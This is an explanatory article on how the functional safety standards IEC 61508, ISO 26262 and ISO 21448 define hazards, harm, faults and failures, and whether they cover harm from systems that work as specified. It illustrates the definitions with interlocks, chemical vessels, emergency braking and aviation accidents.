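# How IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define hazards, and whether they cover harm from systems that work well

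## What do harm, hazard, fault and failure mean in safety standards?

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems functioning correctly. It covers, for example, an interlock that stops a saw when someone opens the guard, and the software that controls a car's brakes. Engineers who build such systems work to published standards, including IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which set out what counts as a danger, how to rate it and what evidence a manufacturer should collect. These three standards deal mostly with things going wrong. It is less clear whether their definitions also cover a system that works well and as specified but still hurts someone.

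IEC 61508 is the general standard and applies across industries. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical engineering, published the first edition in the late 1990s and a revision in 2010. Part 4, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), contains the vocabulary, and IEC's 2025 draft of a third edition adds definitions for artificial intelligence. In an introductory guide, IEC (2004) lists emergency shutdown in chemical plants, railway signalling, crane load indicators and fly-by-wire aircraft controls among the standard's uses. Ladkin (2008) reports in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* that some engineers have worried that the process industries shaped the standard far more than the car industry did.

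In 2011, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The second edition, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2018), added requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with driving functions that can be dangerous even without a fault, because the specification left something out or the technology reached its limits. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) presents the definitions in ISO 21448 alongside those in ISO 26262.

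IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", whatever the cause, and malfunction enters only through the concept of functional safety. ISO 26262 narrows this to a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the item, meaning the vehicle system under study. A note in the standard, reproduced in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, limits this definition to the scope of ISO 26262 and gives "potential source of harm" as the more general meaning. In ISO 21448, the cause is instead hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle.

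### From harm to safety

IEC took its definition of hazard from Guide 51, a joint ISO and IEC document for the committees that write safety standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines a series of terms, each using the one before it. A machine from IEC's guide can illustrate these terms. It has a rotating blade under a hinged solid cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade.

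Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For the operator, it might be a bruise or an amputated hand. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The turning blade, which is meant to cut, is a hazard even when the cover is shut and the machine is working properly. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, such as the operator lifting the cover while the blade is still turning. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as the operator's fingers entering the blade's path.

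Harm need not be sudden. IEC includes slow effects on health, such as those of a toxic release, alongside fire and explosion.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the ISO/IEC definition, that probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. An operator who cleans the blade many times a day has far more exposure than one who cleans it less than once a month. The machine's designers reduce the risk with an interlock. When the cover rises by 5 millimetres or more, a circuit cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, and the blade must stop within one second. The interlock performs a safety function, which means it brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. IEC 61508 sets a separate requirement for how reliably the function must work, expressed as one of four safety integrity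 levels. IEC's example assigns level 2 to the interlock.

Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices such as interlocks second, and information for users last, because even well-designed guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. The guide also tells designers to look for hazards in both the intended use and the foreseeable misuse of a product. Its definitions don't require a fault, so they cover a product that harms people in ordinary use while working as its maker planned.

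The definition of risk gives a rule for one harm at a time, but none for an activity with several possible harms. Ladkin uses cycling as an example. A regular cyclist is certain to get a scratch eventually and has a small chance of being killed by a car. Combining the certainty of harm with the severity of a scratch makes cycling look about as risky as using a screwdriver, while combining it with the severity of death makes cycling look like jumping off a tall building. To assess the activity as a whole, an engineer has to bring in something like an expected loss from outside the standard.

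### Tolerable and unreasonable risk

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable (or "acceptable") risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A safe product may therefore still hurt people. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and they advise committees to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Because this meaning covers only recognized hazards, a product can count as safe while it harms people in a way that nobody has yet thought of.

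Defining safety by accepted risk leaves open who accepts the risk. Ladkin points out that more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, a risk of roughly 1 in 15,000 for each resident, and that people kept driving. If driving shows acceptance, then German roads were safe by definition, and so were every other country's roads, whatever their death tolls. Police campaigns against bad driving would also go against society's values. Guide 51 partly addresses this by calling for a review of the tolerable level of risk whenever technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable, but it doesn't specify who should conduct the review.

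ISO 26262 words its definition differently. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The difference may matter, because people can put up with a risk for years while judging it wrong. A definition based on moral judgment is therefore less exposed to Ladkin's objection than one based on acceptance, but it gives engineers no more help in finding the threshold between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

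In practice, car makers do not put the question to society. They list hazards, rate each one and reduce each until none presents an unreasonable risk by itself, and then they call the system safe. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to add up the risk of the whole system or to look at how unrelated hazards combine. A vehicle with many individually tolerable hazards could therefore pass.

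### What counts as harm

The standards also define harm differently. Guide 51 counts damage to property and the environment as harm in its own right, while ISO 26262 counts only physical injury or damage to people's health. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, is similarly narrow. BSI (2010), the British standards body, describes it as leaving out domestic animals, property and the environment.

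IEC's 1997 draft of the IEC 61508 vocabulary counted damage to property or the environment as harm only where it led to injury or ill health. The 2010 edition drops that condition. Ladkin gives the example of an Airbus A340 from Madrid that landed hard at Quito in November 2007 and overran the runway. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was so badly damaged that its owners had to scrap it. United States regulations class that as an accident. Under the first edition of IEC 61508 it was not a hazardous event, because that edition required harm to people. Under the 2010 wording, the damage to the aircraft counts as harm.

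Under the narrow definition in ISO 26262, an automated car that hits an empty parked vehicle has caused no harm, though its engineers may well treat the crash as a warning of worse ones. None of these definitions mentions financial loss, unfair treatment or reputational damage.

### Fault, error and failure

Fault, error and failure concern what happens inside the equipment, unlike hazard and harm, which concern what happens to people and things. IEC 61508, as quoted by the OPC Foundation, an industrial software body, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform a required function. An error is a discrepancy between a value that the system computes, observes or measures and the true or correct value. A failure is the end of the unit's ability to perform the required function. The 2010 edition, which the OPC Foundation also quotes, adds that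 a failure can be operation in any way other than as required.

Suppose the contacts of the switch on the blade's cover weld together. The weld is a fault. When the operator lifts the cover, the circuit still reads "closed", which is an error. The blade keeps turning, which is a failure of the interlock. These labels depend on where the engineer draws the boundary. For someone who studies the switch alone, its inability to open is already a failure, and the failed switch is then a fault in the larger interlock. IEC's draft explicitly describes how a failure at one level becomes a fault at the next. It adds that a fault can exist without an earlier failure, as with a design mistake, and that a failure can have an external cause, such as lightning, without any internal fault.

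Other standards define these terms differently. In Electropedia, the IEC's general vocabulary, the entry for *fault* (2015) defines it as an inability to perform as required, due to an internal state. A fault in this sense is the condition a unit is in after it fails, whereas IEC 61508 emphasizes that a fault can cause a later failure. According to the Electropedia entry, a fault can also originate in a deficient specification.

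Failures also differ in origin. A random hardware failure results from degradation, such as contacts wearing or insulation breaking down, and occurs at an unpredictable time. Across thousands of switches, however, the failure rate is fairly steady, so engineers can use it in calculations. A systematic failure, in the words of Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation will remove it. If the designers chose a brake that takes two seconds to stop the blade, a new brake of the same model will also take two seconds. Software failures caused by programming mistakes are all systematic, since software does not wear out.

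In a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, *Systematic and random error in systems*, Morgan (2018) called the definition of random hardware failure incomplete. Morgan's example was stray photons that flip a bit in memory. This happens at a random time, but no component has degraded.

The distinction between random and systematic failures determines what evidence an engineer can offer. Random failures can be quantified, though IEC 61508 does not allow anyone to claim, for a single complex safety system, an average probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000 each time the system has to act, or below one in a billion per hour if it acts continuously. For systematic failures, the probability "cannot in general be quantified", according to the standard. Engineers who use the careful methods of specification, design and testing it sets out may instead treat the numerical target as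 met. This convention is based on industrial experience and judgment.

IEC's draft lists human error in the safety requirements specification as a cause of systematic failure, and the 2004 guide lists both incorrect specifications and omissions from them as sources of dangerous failure. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail in the IEC 61508 sense. ISO 26262 also allows for this. Ansys' software manual *ISO 26262 Definitions* includes a note that performing a function "as required" is a stronger condition than performing it "as specified". It is hard to say how much further "as required" goes, because someone has to decide what was required independently of the specification.

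### Three kinds of case

Automatic emergency braking is a simple test case for these definitions. The system monitors the road ahead with a camera or radar and applies the brakes when the driver does not. It can lead to harm in three ways.

Functional safety deals mainly with what happens when a part breaks. For example, the radar loses power and the car does not brake for a stopped lorry, or a short circuit makes it brake hard on an empty motorway. In both cases a fault leads to a failure, and the vehicle departs from its design intent. ISO 26262 covers this and calls it malfunctioning behaviour. IEC 61508 covers such failures for safety systems in general. ISO 21448 leaves broken parts to ISO 26262.

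*Nothing breaks, but the function is inadequate.* Low sun dazzles the camera, and the car does not brake for a pedestrian. The camera performs as its data sheet specifies, and the software runs as written. Koopman and Widen describe such limits as ordinary: not every radar pulse produces a return, no sensor has infinite range, and objects hide one another. ISO wrote ISO 21448 for these cases. In that standard's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness of the function into dangerous behaviour.

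A function can work well, exactly as its makers specified, and still lead to someone getting hurt. For example, a child runs out between parked cars. The system detects the child at the specified distance, brakes with the specified force and stops the car in time. The driver behind is too close and runs into the back of the car, and a passenger suffers a neck injury. If the specification had called for gentler braking, the passenger would have been unhurt but the car would have hit the child, so the injury does not show that the engineers left something out.

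Under Guide 51, the hard-braking car is a hazard, like the turning blade, so somebody has to estimate the risk and decide whether it is tolerable. The risk may well be tolerable if the system prevents many more injuries than it causes. As ISO 26262 is worded, there is no hazard to assess, because nothing malfunctioned. Koopman and Widen read the standard as implicitly assuming that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

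Real cases are harder to classify than the braking example. In San Francisco, driverless taxis sometimes stopped to avoid a crash when they met a situation they could not handle, and got in the way of emergency crews. City responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Koopman and Widen say that nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, though the delays put people at risk. The designers wanted the taxis to stop in such situations, so one engineer could call the result harm from correct performance, or at least a risk of harm. Another could answer that the specification was incomplete because it should have covered fire engines, and would class the incident with the functions that cannot cope.

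## Where does IEC 61508 place the hazard?

IEC 61508 places the hazard in the machine, plant or process that can hurt people, and deals separately with the electronics meant to keep it safe. It calls the dangerous part the equipment under control (EUC), a term that covers almost any equipment used in manufacturing, transport, medicine "or other activities". Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, reads the term broadly enough to include the flow of cars along a road or of aircraft through a block of airspace. Fowler writes that the EUC is "inherently hazardous" whatever form it takes.

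### The equipment and its protection

Suppose a chemical plant has a vessel in which a reaction gives off heat. The vessel and its contents are the equipment under control (EUC). An EUC control system reads the temperature, takes instructions from an operator, and adjusts the feed and the cooling so that the plant makes its product.

Engineers first estimate the EUC risk, which is the risk from the vessel and from its interaction with the control system. Johnson notes in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* that they should assess this risk independently of any countermeasures. Next they decide what risk is tolerable. The difference between the two is the necessary risk reduction, which safety functions have to provide. Bell, an engineer at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) who chaired the IEC working group on functional safety, gives a typical example of a safety function, in which a valve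 opens and lets water into the vessel when the temperature reaches a certain value. The sensor, the logic and the valve together form a safety-related system. Mechanical devices such as pressure relief valves can also provide part of the reduction. The risk that remains is the residual risk.

Engineers do the hazard analysis before any of the protection exists, so they analyse the vessel and its control system. They have to consider normal running as well as unusual modes, faults, foreseeable misuse and deliberate interference. Fowler gives the example of a busy road that pedestrians need to cross. The traffic is the EUC, and drivers' habit of obeying signs and avoiding people is its control system. The main hazard is that moving vehicles and pedestrians are about to occupy the same piece of road at the same time. This hazard arises without any vehicle breaking down or any driver making a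 mistake. The engineers choose between crossing lights, a footbridge and a bypass only after identifying it.

This model includes malfunctions in two places. The control system may fail and cause a hazardous event, as when a feed valve jams open, though the reaction might also run away without any fault. The protection may then fail to respond. Neither malfunction defines the hazard, because, as Bell puts it, "it is the equipment under control that creates the potential hazard".

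However, functional safety covers only some hazards. Ladkin gives the example of a level crossing. Functional safety covers whether the barriers come down when a train approaches, but not whether they have lead paint on them, even though toxic paint is a potential source of harm and so a hazard by the standard's own definition.

### From process plant to a general standard

A chemical plant suits this model well because the dangerous vessel and the shutdown system are different objects, often from different suppliers. During the 1980s, plants began using computers for safety functions in place of simpler hardwired circuits. Computers could check themselves and run more sophisticated interlocks, but they failed in complex ways that engineers could not always predict, and testing alone could not show that they would work when needed. Bell lists problems from those early years, including poorly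 planned introductions of computer control, inadequate safety requirements, and documentation that nobody had checked against the actual plant. HSE wrote guidance, a German draft standard followed, and American bodies produced documents for the process industries. IEC then set out to write one standard for every sector and published the first edition in 1998 (IEC, 2010).

In explaining the draft standard, the engineers Bell and Brazendale (1995) both begin by observing that plant and machinery can cause fires, explosions and radiation overdoses if they malfunction. The standard's definition of hazard is broader than this concern about malfunction, which prompted the work.

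HSE also studied what had gone wrong in 34 incidents involving control systems. It published the results in 1995, and HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis unchanged, on the grounds that its findings still applied. A trade-press article, *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*, gives the breakdown by primary cause:

| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
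| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification and design together make up 59%, which is probably the source of the often-repeated 60% figure. Bell describes these failures as "built in" before the system went into use. Including installation raises the share to 65%.

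Thirty-four incidents is a small sample, and 44% of it is only about 15 cases. Someone also had to choose a single primary cause for each incident, which can't always have been easy. The figures don't measure how often control systems fail. They suggest that an engineer who looks only for broken parts will miss a large share of the causes, and they help to explain why IEC 61508 has so many requirements for the stages before anyone builds the system.

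### Safety integrity levels

Engineers can work out how reliable a safety function must be from how much risk it has to remove. IEC 61508 groups these reliability requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for functions that act rarely and another for functions that act often or all the time. HSE's *Control systems* puts the dividing line at one demand a year. An emergency shutdown is usually needed less often than that, and the control of a car's brakes is needed far more often.

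| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on each demand | High demand or continuous: average dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, not to a piece of equipment. Correctly used, a supplier's term "SIL 3 system" means only that the system can support safety functions up to SIL 3.

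Ladkin reports that many thoughtful engineers consider the SIL requirements beyond repair. According to Ladkin, the software engineer Martyn Thomas objects that a continuous function allowed one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours has no SIL, and therefore no guidance, although people's lives may depend on it. A more serious problem, shown by research in 1993, is that statistical testing cannot feasibly confirm a software failure rate below about 10⁻⁵ per hour, where the SIL scale for continuous functions begins.

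### Protection that works and is not enough

A SIL states how reliably a function must act, but a function can act every time and still do too little. Fowler argues that safety assessments in European rail and air traffic management have concentrated on reliability and neglected this point, and sets it out in an equation. The equation does not appear in IEC 61508, though Fowler derives it from the standard's own model of risk:

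δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(l) − δR(c)

The left-hand side is the risk reduction that the safety functions achieve. δR(max) is the reduction they would achieve if they never failed. This maximum depends on what the functions do and how well they do it, and it is normally less than the whole EUC risk because they cannot deal with some situations. The risk that would remain even with perfect reliability is the minimum achievable risk.

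δR(l) is the reduction lost when a function does not act, as when the water valve sticks shut. δR(c) comes from corrupt action, meaning that a function acts at the wrong time or in the wrong way. If the water valve opens while somebody is inside the empty vessel cleaning it, the protection has created a risk that the vessel did not pose before.

Some invented figures show how much δR(max) can matter. Suppose that the reaction in the vessel runs away 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and that the tolerable rate for the resulting explosion is 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. Dividing the tolerable rate by the demand rate gives the share of demands on which the function may fail:

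0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

That is one demand in 2,000, which falls in the band for SIL 3. The engineers buy a suitable sensor and valve, show that the hardware meets the target, and follow the methods the standard recommends for SIL 3.

Suppose that in 1% of runaways the temperature climbs so fast that the water cannot stop it, even though the valve opens on time. The vessel then explodes at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. This is twenty times the target. A more reliable valve would make almost no difference, because these explosions happen when the valve is working.

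Fowler handles such cases by widening the measure of failure to include demands on which the function acts but does not help, along with total loss and corrupt action. Fowler thinks the standard's target already refers to this wider measure. On that reading, the water valve fails on slightly more than 1% of demands and achieves only SIL 1. If only a stuck valve counts as a failure, it achieves SIL 3. The standard defines the target in terms of "dangerous" failures, so Fowler's reading holds only if a valve that opens on time can still have failed.

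Besides a SIL, IEC 61508 requires a safety requirements specification that describes what each function does, how quickly it must respond and how it should react to abnormal conditions. Engineers who did this work thoroughly could discover the fast runaways before they bought the valve. As Fowler interprets the standard, they should first show that the functions would reduce the risk enough if they never failed, and then decide how much failure they can allow.

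### Mistakes in the safety requirements

Engineers may still get the specification wrong. They may not have known about the fast runaways, or may have specified too high a temperature for the valve to open. The valve then does what its specification requires, but the vessel explodes. IEC 61508 counts this as a systematic failure because it includes specification errors among the causes of such failures. The draft that Bell describes defines any failure of a safety-related system as systematic unless it comes from random hardware failure.

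O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, gives an example of such a mistake. A plant relied on a water supply for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and the staff switched to another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, and pressure trapped in the pipe stopped the alarm from sounding. The instrument could detect low pressure, as specified, but pressure was the wrong thing to measure because its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

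A second alarm of the same type would also have stayed silent. Duplication protects against random failures because two devices seldom break at once, but devices built to the same mistaken specification go wrong together. Engineers sometimes use a different technology or programming language for the second device, though Bell doubts that this helps much with software, since most of the mistakes are in the specification. The error would not show up in a calculation of hardware reliability either. For the reaction vessel, the calculation would still give a failure probability of 0.0005, which leaves out the 1% of demands that the valve cannot handle.

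Treating specification mistakes as failures brings many harmful but "correct" systems within IEC 61508, but this reasoning does not cover systems whose specifications contain no mistake. Suppose that no valve, however large or fast, could have stopped the quickest runaways, and that the engineers knew this and wrote it down. The specification then contains no error, and it is hard to find a failure in any ordinary sense. The explosions are part of Fowler's minimum achievable risk. They still count towards the plant's risk because the hazard lies in the vessel, and the residual risk is still above the tolerable level. The owners therefore have to use a smaller vessel, keep people away from it, find a safer reaction or give up the process.

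### When the control function is the danger

This approach works best when the dangerous equipment, the controls and the protection are separate. Ladkin compares two airliners to show what happens when they are not. On one, the Boeing 767, a hydromechanical interlock is meant to prevent the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft on the runway, from deploying in flight. A Lauda Air 767 crashed in Thailand in May 1991 after a reverser deployed in the air. Later tests showed that ageing rubber seals could shed particles that lodged in a valve and disabled the interlock. The case fits IEC 61508 neatly because the hazard is in the engine, the interlock provides the safety function and the possible failure is in the valve.

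The Airbus A320 has no separate interlock of this kind. Digital logic keeps the reversers and the ground spoilers, which are panels that dump lift after landing, from operating in flight. The logic depends partly on whether the aircraft's weight is on its wheels, and its signals also have other uses. In September 1993 an A320 landed fast on a very wet runway in Warsaw, and for about nine seconds neither the spoilers nor the reversers operated. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Ladkin thinks it inappropriate to speak of a safety function here and would rather say that the design of the logic satisfies a safety requirement. The condition that makes the spoilers safe in the air can be dangerous on the ground if it delays them, so an engineer cannot easily separate the hazard from the protection.

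IEC 61508 lets designers build safety functions into the control system. Anyone who claims that a control function will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running, must also treat the control system as safety-related and meet all the requirements for the corresponding SIL. This stops a manufacturer from relying on a very reliable controller without providing the evidence. But this rule concerns only how often the controller fails, so it doesn't address a controller that works reliably and makes harmful decisions.

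The EUC risk can also be hard to estimate. In air traffic control, the aircraft are the EUC, flight planning is the control system and the controllers who talk to pilots provide the protection. Ladkin points out that nobody has statistics on how often aircraft would collide without controllers, because controllers have been there for as long as the risk has been significant. Fowler avoids this problem by using an option in the standard that lets engineers set a tolerable rate for each hazardous event without first estimating the unprotected risk, though they still have to know how likely the event is to end in harm.

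Replacing the human driver of a car raises the same problem. Fowler considers the driver part of the control system. When the British government promoted self-driving cars in 2021, the transport secretary said that 85% of road accidents involve some human error. Fowler roughly estimates that this would apply to about 1,450 of the 1,752 deaths reported in the year to June 2019. Removing the driver would not necessarily prevent those deaths, because the figures leave out the far larger number of accidents that drivers avoid. An automated system has to avoid those accidents too, which depends on how well it drives when nothing has failed.

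It may be hard to identify any equipment when the system is, for example, a program that calculates drug doses for doctors to prescribe. An engineer could call the treatment the EUC, much as Fowler does with traffic, and call the program its control system. A hazard analysis would then have to cover doses that harm patients in normal use, so the model does not exclude this danger. But there is no safety function to assign a SIL to until someone adds one, such as an independent limit on the dose. That limit could only catch doses that someone had already recognized as dangerous.

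### Ladkin's objections to the definitions

Ladkin also finds the standard's wording too loose. The first edition defines a hazardous event as a hazardous situation that results in harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance in which someone is exposed to a hazard, but it does not define "situation" or "circumstance". It also gives no rule for how directly an event must lead to the harm. Suppose a cyclist rides out of a driveway and a car on the wrong side of the road hits the bicycle. Riding out was a cause of the injury, since the collision would not have happened otherwise, but an investigator would want to focus on the collision. The first edition had no term for an event that leads directly to harm, as the collision does. The 2010 edition partly meets this objection by adding the term "harmful event", with a note that such events can include accidents.

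The definition of a safety function is also a problem, because it refers to achieving or maintaining a "safe state" for the equipment. An airbag protects the people in a crash but does not put the car in a safe state. Ladkin suggests treating it as an "honorary safety function". A note in the 2010 edition seems to cover airbags, since it says that safety-related systems may also reduce the effects of a harmful event, but the main definition still fits them badly.

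A more substantial objection is that IEC 61508, like ISO 26262, has engineers judge risks separately without adding them up. Ladkin's example is a jet fuel that researchers developed to burn less fiercely after a crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration believed the fuel could have saved lives in 32 accidents between 1960 and 1984. But it needed new delivery equipment, which might have made engine failures in flight more likely. An engineer could remove the fire hazard, keep engine failures just within their tolerable level and end up with a higher total risk. The method would not show this increase, even if the fuel worked as intended.

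### The third edition

IEC has nearly finished a third edition. According to IEC, voting on Part 1 (general requirements) and Part 2 (hardware and systems) closed on 13 November 2026. Both parts are still in development, so the 2010 edition remains current. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

The new Part 1 clarifies how human factors and security fit into the hazard analysis, and sets more detailed requirements for people's competence and for the independence of those who check the work. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the protection against systematic failure its components achieve. The draft scope, as BSI presents it, allows certain classes of AI software, some of them only with additional requirements from another document. None of the main changes IEC lists for Part 1 alters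 the EUC model, so the standard still places the hazard in the equipment and its control system.

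## Why does ISO 26262 restrict hazards to malfunctioning behaviour?

ISO 26262 restricts hazards to malfunctioning behaviour largely because it treats a car's intended functions as already safe. Under IEC 61508, engineers identify the hazard in a machine or process and then add protection. Hazard and protection are hard to separate in a car, because the same brakes and electronics slow the vehicle, protect the people in it and can also endanger them. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 instead study an "item", meaning one or more systems that carry out a vehicle function, and work out what could happen if the item departs from its design intent.

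### The definition and the scope clause

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". A note in the standard limits this definition to the scope of the ISO 26262 series and gives a wider meaning, which Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* is the same as Guide 51's. A car maker can therefore comply with ISO 26262 and still know of dangers in the car that fall outside the standard.

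ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent". A car that brakes when nothing is in the way has malfunctioned because the braking is unintended, even if no part of the braking system has broken.

Whether a malfunction can hurt anyone also depends on the surroundings, as *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out. Steering that locks may do no harm in an empty car park but could kill someone on a mountain road. ISO 26262 therefore has a separate term, hazardous event, for the combination of a hazard and an operational situation.

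The scope clause sets the same limit. Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which covers the early concept phase, "does not address the nominal performance of E/E [electrical and electronic] systems". Nominal performance is how well a function works when it has no fault, such as the stopping distance of a car with working brakes. The standard also excludes fire, electric shock and toxic substances unless a malfunction directly causes them. It therefore covers a battery fire caused by failed charging electronics, but not flammable upholstery.

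The longer 2011 clause excluded nominal performance "even if dedicated functional performance standards exist", according to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety concept phase*, and named brake systems and adaptive cruise control among its examples. The exclusion applied whether or not such standards existed, so it also covered the nominal performance of new functions that had none.

### How engineers find and rate hazards

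Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the procedure for listing hazardous events, rating them and setting safety goals. Engineers do it before they settle the details of the hardware and software. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes the steps in the first edition, and the second edition keeps the same order.

The engineers begin by defining the item, describing what it does at the level of the whole vehicle, including its normal behaviour, its limits and its interfaces with its surroundings. An item needs at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. For automatic emergency braking, these could be a radar, a computer and the brakes.

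Next they list the ways in which the item could malfunction. ISO suggests two established techniques. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers take each function, work out how it could fail and trace the consequences. In a hazard and operability study, they apply a set of prompts to each function, as in this example for emergency braking:

| Prompt | Malfunction of emergency braking |
|---|---|
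| Function lost | The car does not brake for a stopped lorry |
| Function given unasked | The car brakes on an empty road |
| Too much | The car brakes at full force when gentle braking would do |
| Too little | The car brakes too weakly to stop in time |
| Wrong time | The car brakes a second late, or goes on braking after the danger has passed |

*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier complaint that ISO 26262 gives few specific guidelines for identifying hazards in a structured way. How complete the list of hazards is depends a good deal on who draws it up.

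The engineers then combine each malfunction with driving situations, including foreseeable misuse. They presume that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly. If they are studying unintended braking, for example, they can assume that the brake lights come on and warn the driver behind. Without this rule they would have to consider combinations of malfunctions across the whole car. The drawback is that the rating relies fully on systems that may have weaknesses of their own.

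Each hazardous event gets three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the car is in the situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently), and engineers can often take it from tables published by the German car industry association. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It depends mainly on whether an ordinary driver could avoid the harm, though ISO's definition also counts whether passengers or people near the vehicle could avoid it.

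These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the requirements are. Schildbach gives a simple alternative to the lookup table, which is to add the three ratings if none of them is zero. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a rating of zero, gives QM (quality management), which requires no safety measures beyond ordinary good engineering.

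### Unintended braking on a motorway

Suppose a malfunction makes a car brake at full force at 120 kilometres per hour in busy motorway traffic. Manufacturers make their own ratings, so the ones here are illustrative. A collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Many cars spend a lot of time in motorway traffic, so exposure is E4. The driver has almost no time to override the brakes and the driver behind has little time to react, so controllability is C3.

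3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D.

Now suppose the designers choose an actuator that can only slow the car gently. A crash could still be fatal and the car is on the motorway just as often, but most drivers would be able to avoid one. The engineers might lower controllability to C2 or C1:

| Controllability | Sum | Rating | Target for random hardware failures that violate the safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|
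| C3 | 10 | ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| C2 | 9 | ASIL C | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| C1 | 8 | ASIL B | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| C0 | not applicable | QM | none |

The hardware targets are those Schildbach gives for the first edition. A million cars that each run for 300 hours a year would run for 300 million hours. Across that fleet, random hardware failures would cause about three such events a year at the ASIL D target and about thirty at the ASIL C target. Schildbach says that systems developed under the standard eventually do far better than these figures, which serve as goals for the development process.

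The engineers finish by writing a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the system must not apply full braking without an obstacle ahead". The goal has the same ASIL as the event, and the more detailed requirements that engineers derive from it inherit that level. One might require the camera and radar to agree before the car brakes hard.

HARA assumes that a malfunction occurs and rates the consequences, so none of the three ratings measures how likely the malfunction is. The ASIL then limits how often the malfunction may occur. The whole procedure therefore depends on there being a malfunction. Putze and colleagues note that even the definition of exposure refers to a "failure mode", so the term does not properly apply to a function that has not failed. As a result, engineers never rate the rear-end collision that follows when a car correctly brakes hard for a child, however severe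 the injury.

### Testing the reasons for the restriction

The ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it, according to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). ISO stated this assumption outright only in that later standard. The scope clauses of ISO 26262 don't explain why the assumption was reasonable, but their wording and engineers' accounts of the standard point to three reasons.

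When ISO 26262 was written, car makers already had a good idea of what their systems should do. Ward (2024), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, writes that the standard was conceived in the context of "commodity" systems such as braking and steering. The 2011 clause also mentions separate standards for performance. Schildbach similarly says that the safety of the intended function was trivial or of minor relevance for airbags and stability control. ISO still accepts this reasoning, since ISO 21448 is not meant for existing functions with well-established verification methods, such as these two.

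Adaptive cruise control fits the argument less well. It measures the distance to the car in front and adjusts the speed, so its safety depends on how well it perceives traffic and how much distance its designers chose to leave. In 2011 ISO listed it beside brake systems as a function whose nominal performance ISO 26262 did not cover. But in 2022 ISO used it to show how an incomplete specification of the following distance can leave a car too close to the one ahead. So the first reason was strong for brakes but already doubtful for some functions on the market when ISO published the first edition.

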